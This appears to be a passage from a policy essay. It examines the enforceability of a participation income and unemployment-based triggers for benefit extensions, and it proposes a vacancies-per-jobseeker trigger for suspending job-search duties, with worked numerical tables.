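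De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007) argued in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* that nobody could run a participation income as promised. Unlike paid work, caring for a neighbour or helping at a food bank often leaves no record. Officials would have to decide which activities count and then check whether people do them, which would be expensive and intrusive. Accepting people's word would make the income almost unconditional, while accepting only what is easy to verify would exclude many of the carers and volunteers the scheme was meant to recognise.

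Suppose a country pays 1,000 a month to 100 million adults. Records of jobs, pensions, disability, study and young children show that 85 million qualify. The other 15 million have to declare what they do, and 1 million of them do nothing that qualifies. A yearly check costs 200 per person. It catches half of the 1 million who don't qualify, but also wrongly stops a year's payments to 5 percent of the 14 million who follow the rule.

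| Result over a year | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the checks | 15 million checked | 3 billion |
| Payments stopped correctly | 500,000 | 6 billion |
| Payments stopped by mistake | 700,000 | 8.4 billion |

The checks save more money than they cost, even excluding savings from payments stopped by mistake. But they take the income from more contributors than non-contributors. Fewer errors would improve this result, though errors are likely when checking care and informal volunteering.

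A defender of the scheme can reply that it doesn't need such checks. If officials used records where they could and accepted declarations from everyone else, payments to the million non-contributors would cost 12 billion, or 1 percent of the total. Atkinson wanted to win support for a broad payment, and a light condition might achieve that by expressing the idea that everyone should contribute. It would also give carers and volunteers a recognised role, which may matter given how much the stigma of unemployment seems to hurt.

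That reply makes sense if nearly unconditional support is acceptable. It is much less convincing for voters who want the condition enforced, because one news story about someone who declared 35 hours of volunteering and did none could damage the scheme. A government could limit the harm by checking a small random sample and asking for repayment only when the evidence was clear, but it would still have to admit that it was mostly trusting people.

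### Duties that stop when jobs run out

The conditions described so far are the same whether jobs are plentiful or scarce. A trigger changes the rules automatically when a statistic crosses a set level. In American states that have adopted the option, extended benefits add 13 weeks of unemployment payments when the state's average unemployment rate over three months reaches 6.5 percent, and 20 weeks when it reaches 8 percent. The rate must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same months of either of the previous two years.

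That second test would end the extra weeks too early in a lasting slump. Suppose unemployment rises from 5 to 9 percent and stays there. The extra weeks are available in the first two years because 9 is well above 5. In the third year, the state can compare 9 percent only with 9 percent, so the extension stops although jobs are as scarce as before. The stricter definition of suitable work also applies during the extra weeks, so claimants can receive benefits for longer but face a stricter duty to accept work.

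Other triggers do suspend work requirements. Under the 2025 law, states can ask to waive the food stamp time limit in areas where unemployment is above 10 percent. They can also excuse people from the Medicaid work requirement in counties where unemployment reaches 8 percent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. With national unemployment at 4 percent, the Medicaid threshold is 6 percent.

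Benefit extensions tied to the unemployment rate can fail to start when one occupation collapses. If call-centre staff make up 2 percent of a state's workforce and all of them lose their jobs, unemployment rises from 4 to about 6 percent. That is too low for extended benefits, and well below the 8.5 percent at which Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks. The rate also falls when people stop looking for work, as it did in November 2026.

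A better trigger would compare vacancies with the people who need them. For example:

1. Every quarter, the agency counts the local vacancies that people from an occupation could fill with no more than three months' training.
2. It divides these by the number of people competing for them, including those who gave up looking within the past year.
3. If the result is below 0.5, it suspends the duty to search for the next quarter.
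4. The duty returns after two quarters in a row above 0.7.

During a suspension, people would still confirm that they were out of work and report any earnings, and advisers would still offer help. The benefit would stay the same.

The threshold of 0.5 openings per applicant comes from the earlier example of a town with 100 applicants, where a month of checks and advice cost 200 per person and each extra job filled saved 1,500. With 50 openings, one more applicant raises the expected number of filled jobs by 0.13, which saves about 200. With fewer openings, the duty costs more than it saves. If the checks and advice cost only 50 per person, the threshold falls to about 0.3, so a cheaper duty is worth keeping for longer as openings decline.

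| Quarter | Vacancies | Jobseekers | Vacancies per jobseeker | Search duty next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 | Applies |
| 2 | 720 | 1,200 | 0.60 | Applies |
| 3 | 630 | 1,400 | 0.45 | Suspended |
| 4 | 825 | 1,500 | 0.55 | Suspended |
| 5 | 1,050 | 1,400 | 0.75 | Suspended |
| 6 | 1,040 | 1,300 | 0.80 | Applies |

With a single threshold of 0.5, the duty would have returned after the fourth quarter, when jobs were still scarce. The gap between 0.5 and 0.7 stops the rules from changing every few months. The definition of a jobseeker matters just as much. If 400 of the 1,400 people in the third quarter had stopped looking for work and the agency had left them out, the ratio would have been 0.63 and the duty would have continued, even though no more jobs were available.

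Claimants can't easily manipulate this trigger, but employers and governments can. Employers sometimes advertise jobs they don't intend to fill, and AI makes adverts easy to produce. Counting new hires as well as vacancies would help the agency detect this. A government that wanted to keep the duty could also define occupations so broadly that there always seemed to be enough jobs, for instance by counting care work as open to every former actuary. It would be safer for an independent statistics office to define the occupations than for the ministry that pays the benefit to do so.
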